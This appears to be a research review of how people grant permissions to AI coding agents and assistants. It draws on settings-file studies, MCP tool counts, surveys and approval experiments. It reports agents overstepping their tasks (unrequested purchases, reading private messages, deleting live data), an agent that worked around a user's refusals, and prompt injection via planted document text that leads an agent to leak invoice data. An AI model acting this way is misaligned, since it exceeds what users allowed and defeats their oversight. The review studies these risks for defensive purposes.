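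Most academic work so far concerns a different type of file, in which developers instruct the agent in ordinary language. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) covers eight ways of configuring coding agents and cites earlier work by the same team, which found that most repositories use only instruction files. Such a file may tell an agent to ask before deleting anything, but the agent can fail to comply. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, treats these instructions as advice and permission rules as enforced controls, and calls confusing the two a persistent mistake.

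The most relevant measurement comes from *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026), which examined 6,145 agent configuration files in a study of 10,008 public repositories. Fewer than 1% declared any limit on the agent's permissions, compared with 33% of the files that set up GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a project's code. Madatha calls this result indicative only, because the program that searched for limits was fragile and correctly identified just 31 cases. Some of the formats also have no way to declare a permission. The low share is therefore better evidence of where developers write their limits than of whether they have any. Madatha works for a technology company and uses the study to argue for a control system he designed.

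His firmest finding is that 10.1% of the files were exact duplicates of a file in an independent repository, after adjusting for projects that began as copies of others. In about three quarters of the matching pairs, the two files belonged to different organisations. If people copy permission rules as freely as instructions, some will have broad rules that they never chose in response to a prompt.

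### 177,436 tools for agents

Settings files show what users allow an agent to do with its tools. To find out what tools exist, Stein collected public MCP servers, small programs that each offer an agent one or more tools. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, unrelated code and servers with no clearly described tools left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

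Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read or search for data, reasoning tools plan or analyse, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email.

| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools grew from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes the change mainly to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools of all kinds made up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads, and nearly all downloads of general-purpose servers involved action tools.

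Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came next, with 18% of the tools but only 5% of server downloads. Stein also used a US survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect others. Most action tools served occupations with medium stakes, such as computer systems administration. In high-stakes occupations, the tools usually helped with less critical parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, processed images but did not authorise prescriptions.

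To check the labels, Stein had people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning label samples without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, 78% of the time on a server's field of work, and 72% of the time on whether a server was general-purpose. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.7 for the first of these labels and about 0.3 for the other two. The labels behind the growth in action tools are therefore more reliable than those behind the figures for general-purpose tools.

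Thirteen servers accounted for 79.3% of all MCP server downloads on npm, one of the two download sites Stein used, so a wrong label on one of them could noticeably change the results.

### Why a download is not access

Stein used downloads as a stand-in for usage, but a downloaded server can't act until someone connects it to an agent and, often, supplies a credential. A server for sending cryptocurrency, for example, needs the key to a wallet. The agent's settings may then require approval for each call or block the tool entirely. Even if nothing blocks the tool, the agent may never need to call it.

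Many downloads don't reflect a new decision by anyone. A company that sets up a fresh virtual machine for every job may download the same server each time. Stein suggests that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, rather than which are in routine use.

Stein's download figures leave out access granted through servers that run on someone else's machine and through the ready-made connectors in chatbots such as Claude, which many ordinary users would use to connect an email account. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download records.

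Stein counted each download of a server as one use of every tool it contains. Suppose a server has three tools for reading files and seven for changing them, and a thousand people download it only to read. Stein's method would count 3,000 uses of perception tools and 7,000 of action tools. The rise from 27% to 65% is good evidence that developers increasingly install software that can act, but it doesn't establish that 65% of what agents do is action.

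The start of the trend is also less certain, because there were only about 80,000 downloads in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026. Stein's summary for the AI Security Institute gives the starting share as 24% instead of 27%. Stein recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 for older servers and in February 2026 for newer ones, so the study may count early downloads of a server as including tools that were added later.

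MCP is also only one way for agents to reach outside systems. In the public coding logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, agents used the command line far more than MCP. Coding agents can write their own tools, too. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the MCP servers created in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025, and expects the method to stop working if agents start building tools whenever they need them.

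### Tools that can move money

Finance was an exception to the general pattern, with more action tools in its high-stakes occupations than Stein's trend line predicted. In work connected to a collaboration with the Bank of England, Stein had the model score each server on a scale of payment autonomy:

| Level | What the server can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to do with payments | A file manager |
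| 1 | Show information about payments | Reading bank balances and past transactions |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link, without paying | Producing a link for a customer to pay |
| 3 | Pay through another company's service | A payment through Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Pay directly, with full control | Sending cryptocurrency from a wallet |

Six people checked a sample of these scores and agreed with the model 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42.

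The number of payment servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about 8% of the servers in the study. Stein's main text describes them as servers that can execute payments, which would mean levels 3 and 4. The caption of the chart that the figures come from describes them as servers with any payment tools, which could include some that only read invoices or create links. The institute's summary gives totals of 46 in January 2025 and over 1,200 a year later, and says there was a notable concentration of cryptocurrency tools that allow direct and potentially irreversible transactions.

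The 34-fold increase in payment tools roughly matched the growth in MCP tools of all kinds, which increased about 36-fold over the same period. The figures therefore don't show that developers were turning to payments in particular. Still, there were far more ways for an agent to lose someone's money than a year earlier.

Despite its name, the scale mostly measures access. A level 4 server can send money without going through another company, but the agent using it may still have to ask its user before every transfer. The scale also misses some ways to pay. In Stein's instructions to the model, a server that can run any command and control the mouse and keyboard scores 0, because payments aren't its purpose. An agent with that server could buy something on any shopping site where the user is logged in.

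The UK AI Security Institute's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, treated such tools very differently. It sorted more than 1,000 finance-related servers into five levels and put computer use at the top, above cryptocurrency transfers. Among servers published between December 2024 and July 2025, the share in the top two levels grew, most sharply in the final month. The institute relied on public listings and didn't check whether the servers could do what their publishers claimed.

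Both analyses count what developers published, not purchases that agents made. Still, the earlier finding is a reason for caution about Stein's scale, because as general-purpose tools become more popular, a count of dedicated payment tools will miss more of the agents that can pay.

### Tools with more access than they need

The credential someone gives a tool often determines how much damage an agent can do with it. An agent that summarises email only needs to read messages, but the login behind its tool may also let it send and delete them. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives this example and another of a file tool that can access the user's entire home folder when it only needs one project. It also describes how permissions build up when new features require more access and nobody removes the permissions that old features needed. An agent with several such tools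 has all their permissions combined. The catalogue doesn't estimate how common these problems are.

Researchers have also measured what a caller must present before a server will run its tools. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examines flaws in how remote servers handle OAuth logins. It also cites earlier work by Prakash, who found that servers with no authentication were widespread. A server without a login isn't necessarily dangerous, since one that gives out weather forecasts may have nothing to protect. Even with an OAuth login, a developer can request more access than the tool needs.

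Some servers without a login have a great deal to protect. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 internet-facing MCP servers and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. Across a wider group of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools for running shell commands that required no credential. The tools were identified partly from names and descriptions such as `run_command`, and one server can have several, so the number of exposed machines is smaller than 687. Anyone who can reach such a server over the network can send it commands directly, bypassing the permission prompts and allow rules in a user's own agent.

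## What software practitioners say they allow

A settings file shows what its owner allowed but gives little idea of what the owner meant to allow, so researchers have to ask. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, most of them at large companies, between June and August 2026, then based a survey on the interviews. Of the 115 people who completed it, eight had not noticed agents asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the permission questions.

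### The limits people state

| Kind of access or request | Answer | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More willing to grant | 98.1% |
| Access in a controlled or isolated environment | More willing to grant | 82.2% |
| Access with clear bounds | More willing to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less willing to grant | 69.2% |
| A request that doesn't fit the task | Less willing to grant | 67.3% |
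| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Root access | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deletion | Would never grant | 23.4% |

Root is the administrator account on Mac and Linux computers, and it can change almost anything on the machine. People usually run a command as root by putting `sudo` before it.

Most respondents ruled out sensitive data and root access, but 38% did not rule out the first and 44% the second. Those respondents weren't necessarily willing to grant access and may decide case by case, as many interviewees did. Salerno and colleagues found that people would accept a permission in one situation and refuse it in another, depending on the task, the scope of the access and where the agent was running.

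Far fewer people ruled out deletion, probably because they can often recover deleted files. Nobody can take back a leaked document, so it makes sense to be stricter about sensitive data. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover files, but still asked agents to justify deletions and preferred to carry them out personally. An agent had once asked this interviewee for permission to delete the C drive, the main disk on a Windows computer.

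### How people say they handle requests

About half of the respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some people evidently chose more than one answer. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate.

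About three quarters of people (76.6%) also said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Focusing on risky requests is a sensible way to cope with a lot of prompts, but it works only if users can recognise the risky ones. A Python command that deletes a folder can look much like one that runs a test.

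Interviewees who had stopped reading gave practical reasons. One said clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Another described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the agent's work, and shipping it once it passed a test. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn companies against treating repeated approvals as evidence of what a user wants.

In the same survey, respondents described themselves more favorably when asked a more general question, with 70.1% saying they pay close attention to permissions. At least 22% said this without also saying they read requests carefully. Some of them may check only the file or command named in a request and count that as close attention.

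### How far developers let agents work alone

In late April 2026, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other working professionals. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. The question was whether people currently allow agents to complete tasks without their intervention, and Stack Overflow offered five answers:

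| Answer | What it meant | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Reviewing all output before the agent changes anything or accesses any file | 36% |
| Rarely | Reviewing most of the work, with frequent stops | 24% |
| Sometimes | Letting the agent work alone on simple tasks, but often halting complex ones | 19% |
| Often | Letting it work alone on simple and complex tasks, with close monitoring and occasional stops | 15% |
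| Mostly | Letting it work for long periods on either kind of task without intervention | 6% |

"Never" and "rarely" add up to 60%, and rounding can't explain the difference from 63%. Stack Overflow also writes that 60% of respondents block agents from making unapproved system changes, which may refer to the same two answers. If so, "block" is too strong. Only the 36% who chose "never" described anything like a block, because people who chose "rarely" said they review most of the work, which leaves some changes that nobody reviewed first.

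Many respondents who chose "never" probably meant only that they check edits before accepting them. About half of the respondents had used Claude Code in the previous six months. In Manual mode, its file tools read files in the project folder without asking, so users can't review everything before the agent accesses a file unless they add stricter rules.

Only 59% of the respondents used agents at work. If no one else answered the question, the percentages are based on about 650 people. Many were fairly new to agents, since daily use had risen from 14% in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey to 37%. In Anthropic's records, newer users chose full auto-approve about half as often as the most experienced users, so a sample with many newcomers should report closer supervision.

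The results also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, about twice the 21% who chose "often" or "mostly" in April. But respondents to the Salerno survey could report several ways of overseeing an agent, so the 40.2% could include people who leave an agent alone only while it writes tests. In April, respondents had to choose the one answer that best described their current work.

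Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) followed in the autumn and was much larger, with 30,903 responses. Of those who answered a question on trust, 48% said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and 6.6% said they trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions. These answers are about output, and a person can distrust an agent's code but still give the agent access to a whole computer.

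The same survey found that 20% of developers who use AI use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) concludes that AI gets "shown the door" once code reaches production. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because it measures what developers use AI for, not what it can access. A developer may use an agent only to write code but keep the production database login on the same machine.

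### Professional developers who keep control

"Vibe coding" means telling an agent what to build and accepting the code without carefully reading it. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Professional Software Developers Don’t Vibe, They Control* that experienced developers don't work this way. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers use agents on their own projects for about 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years of professional experience.

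Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, all working on something unfamiliar, told the agent what they needed and watched how the program behaved, without necessarily reading the code. The remaining developer used the agent to explain some code and made the changes himself. Developers also kept the jobs small, with agents carrying out an average of 2.1 steps per prompt. Two developers had written plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent do more than six at once.

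This is good evidence that these developers controlled the design and quality of their software, but much weaker evidence about the access they gave agents. Huang and colleagues counted each separate request from a developer as a step, and one step can take many commands. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, each prompt led to about ten actions on average. A developer could therefore ask for two small changes, read every line of the resulting code, and never check which files the agent read or which commands it ran.

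Two of the developers rejected software packages that their agents tried to install, which is closer to control over access. Another developer's agent was supposed to be drawing diagrams but changed a file he was working on, and he noticed only afterward.

Watching people work avoids errors of memory. However, the participants knew researchers were recording their screens and had to explain aloud what they were doing, which may have made them more careful than usual. Huang and colleagues also looked for people who were likely to be having some success with AI.

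JetBrains, which makes programming software, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) found that agents wrote about 47% of the average respondent's code without help. About 22% of the developers, and about a quarter of the senior ones, said agents wrote more than 80% of their code. Developers who delegate nearly all the writing can still review everything, but they have more to review, and the line-by-line checking seen in 2025 may have become less common.

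### Stated limits and recorded behaviour

These answers can differ from the usage records without anyone having broken their word. If 60% of a group say they would never grant something and 50% of the same group have granted it, at least 10% must have granted it despite saying they never would. But if the two shares add up to 100% or less, they may be made up of entirely different people.

| Would never grant | Nearest recorded figure | Smallest possible overlap |
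|---|---|---|
| Deletion, 23.4% | An allow rule for `rm`, in 22.2% of the settings files UpGuard collected | None |
| Sensitive data, 61.7% | A rule allowing nearly any command, for about 24% or 48% of active Claude Code users, depending on how one reads Anthropic's figures | None, or 10% |
| Sensitive data, 61.7% | Use of bypass mode or "don't ask again" for a shell command at some point, by 62% of Claude Code users | 24% |

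The deletion figures are consistent with each other, since more than three quarters of respondents never ruled deletion out. Many of the 62% in the last row may have only turned off prompts for one harmless test command, so the apparent conflict there may not be real.

The middle row is the most informative because a rule that allows nearly any command exposes sensitive data. The overlap would be as small as the table shows only if people who state strict limits almost always avoided broad rules. If stated limits were unrelated to saved rules, the overlap would be about 15% or 30%. The true overlap could be anywhere between the table's figure and these, or even higher. These estimates also treat two different groups of people as if they were one.

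People's accounts of reading permission prompts are equally hard to refute. Anthropic has published approval rates for Claude Code of 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August, but users could approve that many prompts even if they read each one carefully.

The gap between what practitioners say and what their settings show is wider for limits set in advance. Half of the respondents (50.5%) told Salerno and colleagues that they constrain agents before work starts, for example through configuration or skills, which are files of instructions. Only 1.1% of the settings files UpGuard collected contained a rule forbidding an action. Some people keep such rules elsewhere or use a sandbox, but some of the 50.5% have probably only given the agent a written instruction.

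### How "never" can coexist with broad access

Agents often don't need to ask before reading sensitive data. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code why an application can't connect to its database. The agent can open the project's `.env` file without a permission prompt, which sends the whole file, including the database password, to the model. The programmer granted that access by starting the agent in the folder, but could still sincerely say that they would never give an agent a password. People who say they would never grant access to sensitive data probably imagine an agent asking for it by name.

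Nearly everyone is more willing to grant read-only access than write access, which makes password leaks more likely. An agent that can only read files can't delete a folder, but it can read a password and, if it can also send data over the network, pass it on.

Broad shell rules have the same effect on a larger scale. Someone who allows every Python command usually wants to stop approving test runs, but they have also given the agent access to private documents and saved logins, perhaps without thinking about it.

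Root access is better protected because the operating system enforces the limit. `sudo` normally asks for a password, and an allow rule in the agent's settings doesn't remove that step. Never granting root helps protect the operating system, but an agent can still read or delete the user's own files, such as photographs and unfinished work, without it.

Even an explicit refusal may cover less than the user intended. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that agents are designed to look for another way when one is blocked, which is often what the user wants. They suggest that products let people choose between refusing one action, such as opening a password file, and ruling out anything that would require the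 password.

Another interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent went beyond the request while staying within the access it had been given. A list of things a user would never allow does not protect against that kind of mistake.

A few interviewees enforce their limits by blocking particular commands or credentials while approving most other actions in bulk, and others rely on a sandbox. For these people, "never" may roughly describe what the agent can do, but for the rest it describes what they want. The 61.7% therefore can't be used to estimate how many users' agents lack access to sensitive data.

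### Other reasons the answers may differ from the records

The survey respondents may be more careful than the people in the records. Salerno and colleagues recruited through their own industry contacts, social media, Reddit communities on software development and AI agents, and interviewees who passed the survey on. They did not pay participants, and they acknowledge that people with strong experiences or opinions about permissions may have been more likely to take part. Such people could be unusually cautious or heavy users tired of permission prompts, so it isn't clear which way this skews the results.

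Removing the eight people who hadn't noticed permission requests probably made the remaining group look more careful. Someone who always works in bypass mode might never see a request, and would then have had no chance to report using that mode in the later questions. Eight people are too few to change the main results much, but similar users could make up a larger share of the population.

The other surveys have similar weaknesses. Anyone can take Stack Overflow's annual survey, and the company promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Our World in Data therefore cautions that the respondents are not a random sample of developers. Huang and colleagues emailed 4,141 GitHub users and received responses from about 6%. They discarded five that appeared to be written entirely by GPT-4.1.

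The populations also differ in ways that could affect how much access people grant. Anthropic's records cover only Claude Code, while the surveys mix users of many products. Salerno and colleagues did not collect the information needed to separate users by product. JetBrains found that 42% of developers who mainly use Codex have agents write more than 80% of their code, compared with 32% of those who mainly use Claude Code. That share was about twice as high in East Asia as in Europe. More than half of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed worked in Sweden or Brazil, and none worked in China. If people who delegate more code also grant more access, a different mix of countries and products would have produced looser limits.

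Even in a representative sample, people can also misremember their habits or describe them too favourably. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. These were different groups answering in different ways, so the contrast doesn't prove overconfidence. But 62.6% of survey respondents also said they sometimes doubt that agents are doing what they claim, which is hard to reconcile with full understanding.

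Sampling error matters less than any of these. For a random sample of 107 people, the margin of error on the 61.7% figure would be about nine percentage points either way, and wording and recruitment could have shifted the figure by much more. A larger survey of the same kind would narrow that margin but wouldn't show whether people keep to their limits. To learn that, researchers would have to ask developers what they would never allow and then, with their consent, check their settings and session logs.

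## Experiments on what people approve

Experiments can show whether people notice bad requests, which approval rates from usage logs can't, because the experimenters write the bad requests and count how many people approve. Several teams ran such experiments on agents in 2026. People refused 13.6% of dangerous commands in the largest experiment, and about 60% of the actions that nobody had asked the agent to take in another.

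### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. It published the results in August 2026, alongside its figures on allow rules and bypass mode. The testers worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

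Testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%). Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved, and allowed only six that the testers refused.

Judging by these figures, the testers would have added almost nothing as a second check. They refused 5% of the 116 commands that automated review let through and 15% of those it blocked. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

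Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. But even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the command, so fatigue from that session can't be the main reason for the approvals.

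This is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users, because a careful and knowledgeable reader would have refused a clearly dangerous command. It also fits poorly with the survey in which about half of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, although the testers and the survey respondents were different people.

### How far the result applies to real work

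With 1,053 testers, the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger problem, because the testers had no files, customers or passwords of their own at risk. People have little reason to protect a machine they know exists only for a study, and paid testers may mainly want to finish. The testers might refuse more often on their own computers, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual.

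It isn't clear how well the testers understood the commands. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but its chart caption, which Willison quotes, calls them paid developers. Some people who test software for a living seldom use a command line and might not recognise a dangerous command even if they read it.

Anthropic didn't publish the commands or say how many different ones it used. This most affects the automated reviewer's 89% score, which would be based on only a few dozen cases if the testers saw variations on a few dozen commands, however many people took part. Anthropic also didn't report how often the testers or the reviewer refused harmless commands in the study, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

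Willison points out that automated review still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. It may miss more when the danger is less obvious. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of the automated review on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but details such as the intended target were not. In those tests, the review missed significantly more than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real use, particularly because it didn't check file edits.

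As with those usage figures, Anthropic stood to benefit from a low score for manual approval. The study also compared the automated reviewer only with Claude Code's own prompts, and people might do better with prompts that explain more.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions also found seriously harmful actions in a smaller share of flagged sessions under automated review than under manual approval. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to such analysis. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% under automated review. Unlike the testers, these users faced real consequences. However, they chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing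 different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, which may be a small and unusual part of all sessions.

### An assistant that goes beyond its task

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 US residents who don't work in software. On 4 and 5 August 2026, each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Each session took about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants saw a plain-language description of each action, with the amount, recipient or data involved.

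Each participant used one of three permission designs:

| Design | How it worked | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-by-action approval | The participant decided on every action | 34 | 18 | 142 of 238 (60%) |
| Automated review | A model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant | 44 | 10 | 166 of 308 (54%) |
| User-written rules | The participant set rules in advance, and the software applied them | 35 | 10.9 on average | 97 of 245 (40%) |

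After adjusting for differences between the actions, Yan estimates that user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than action-by-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

In Yan's version of automated review, the model could only allow an action or refer it to the participant, and it referred all seven cases of overreach. The 54% therefore measures how often participants refused, and it can't be compared with the 89% that Anthropic's reviewer blocked by itself.

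The participants who approved actions one by one were clearly paying some attention, because they allowed about 94% of the necessary actions and refused most of the overreach. Their refusals also depended heavily on the action. Only 12% refused a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which is harmless and arguably helpful, but 79% refused a public post announcing the trip. Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, since someone may be glad to have travel insurance they didn't ask for.

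Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for user-written rules alone, who made up 19 of the 35 in that group. These later recruits don't explain the result, because the gaps were somewhat larger among the people assigned at random, at 25.0 and 19.0 percentage points.

### Why "ask" gave so little protection

Participants who wrote rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Nearly half of these participants chose "ask" for all four.

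The rules decided relatively few cases of overreach in advance. Of the 245 overreaching actions, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. Participants received prompts for the remaining 199 and approved 133. They had therefore individually approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that the assistant carried out under user-written rules.

An "ask" rule only produces the same prompt that the user would have seen without any rules, so it can protect no better than the user's answer. That explains why the rules didn't help, but not why this group did worse. If its members had refused prompts as often as the people who approved every action, the group would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, almost the same as action-by-action approval. The whole shortfall came from a higher approval rate:

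| Overreaching action | Approved in action-by-action approval | Approved after an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
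| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |

The difference can't be explained by the most cautious people choosing "never", which would have removed them from the right-hand column. Even if everyone whose rule prevented a prompt had been asked and had refused, the group would still have approved 133 of 245 overreaching actions (54%), compared with 40% in action-by-action approval. People who had just told the assistant to ask them may have taken each prompt as a sign that it was behaving properly, but Yan's experiment can't test this explanation.

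Choosing "ask" was reasonable for most categories. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport, and the "never" rules that participants did set blocked 11 necessary actions. The exception was private information, where every action was overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything necessary. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, though participants couldn't have known when they set the rule that every action in that category would be overreach.

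Yan also made a small comparison, missing from the surveys of developers, between what people say they would never allow and what they then do. Before the simulated day, participants said what they would want the assistant to do in eight situations, several of which matched actions it later tried to take. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" about an action but was later prompted to approve it because their rule said "ask". Participants approved the action in 24 of these cases (43%), and 17 of the 35 participants did so at least once. They may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the details, but their earlier answers were a poor guide to what the assistant ended up doing.

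Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them.

### Why the refusal rates differ so much

Neither experiment put anything of the participants' own at risk, so low stakes can't explain why people refused about 60% of the bad requests in one and 13.6% in the other. The difference in danger ought to have had the opposite effect, since Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous and most of Yan's overreach was fairly mild. The experiments differed in several other ways:

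| | Anthropic | Yan, action-by-action approval |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' task | A coding study | Supervising an assistant |
| Bad requests | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more ordinary ones | 7 of 18 |
| Text of the prompt | A command | A plain description of the action |
| Bad requests refused | 13.6% | 60% |

Session length matters least. Even early on, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so shorter sessions would have closed little of the gap.

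The participants' task probably matters a good deal. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", just after asking them whether an assistant should read their messages or buy things unprompted. Anthropic's testers were coding when the prompts interrupted them. Developers may also be focused on the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some kinds of action without close review.

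Other experiments fit this explanation. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do ordinary tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job applicant's CV skewed the agent's ranking of the candidates. Most participants had said beforehand that they often check AI output. When the only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% reported afterwards that they had noticed something unusual. The figure was 20.0% with a reminder beside every response, and 25.0% when an alert interrupted people at the suspicious output and made them acknowledge it. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are uncertain, but most people in every group did not report noticing anything unusual.

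By contrast, the 22 participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mostly watched recordings of an agent using websites with manipulative designs. They could let the recording continue or skip ahead to object. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as evidence that oversight helps people avoid such designs, though it also narrows their attention.

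Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to each judge 12 proposed actions, half of them malicious. With a conventional short prompt, the volunteers refused 45% of the malicious actions. As in Yan's experiment, reviewing was their only task and bad requests were common. The result is much closer to Yan's than to Anthropic's.

The experiment also shows how much the content of a prompt can matter. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Text planted in a document makes the agent copy the full invoice data into `report.csv` and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so someone who sees only this request cannot tell that it breaks the user's instruction.

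Hossain and colleagues compared four versions of the prompt, with 20 people using each:

| What the prompt showed | Malicious actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
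| The same information, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point decline, so it may not be real. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer. Anthropic says developers can face prompts for dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and few people would spend half a minute on each.

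Permission prompts for coding agents often show even less than a short description would. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of the 290 reports it analysed to prompts that showed a command, such as `python3 setup.py`, but not its effect on the user's files. If an expert could see that Anthropic's commands were dangerous but some testers could not, wording could explain much of the difference from Yan's result.

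No experiment has separately varied the participants' task, the wording of the requests and the proportion of bad ones, so their individual effects are unknown. In ordinary use, people usually have other work to do, and bad requests are probably rare. Anthropic's study is more realistic in those respects, so its 13.6% is probably closer than Yan's 60% to how often a busy developer would stop a dangerous command. Yan's result is a better guide to what people can do when they concentrate on a short series of clearly worded requests.

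### Approval fatigue

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" to describe how people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is a form of habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they encounter it. The problem predates AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, in which people accepted consent dialogs more or less automatically when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. They also cite 2012 work by Felt and colleagues, who found that few Android users paid attention to, or understood, the permissions that apps requested at installation.

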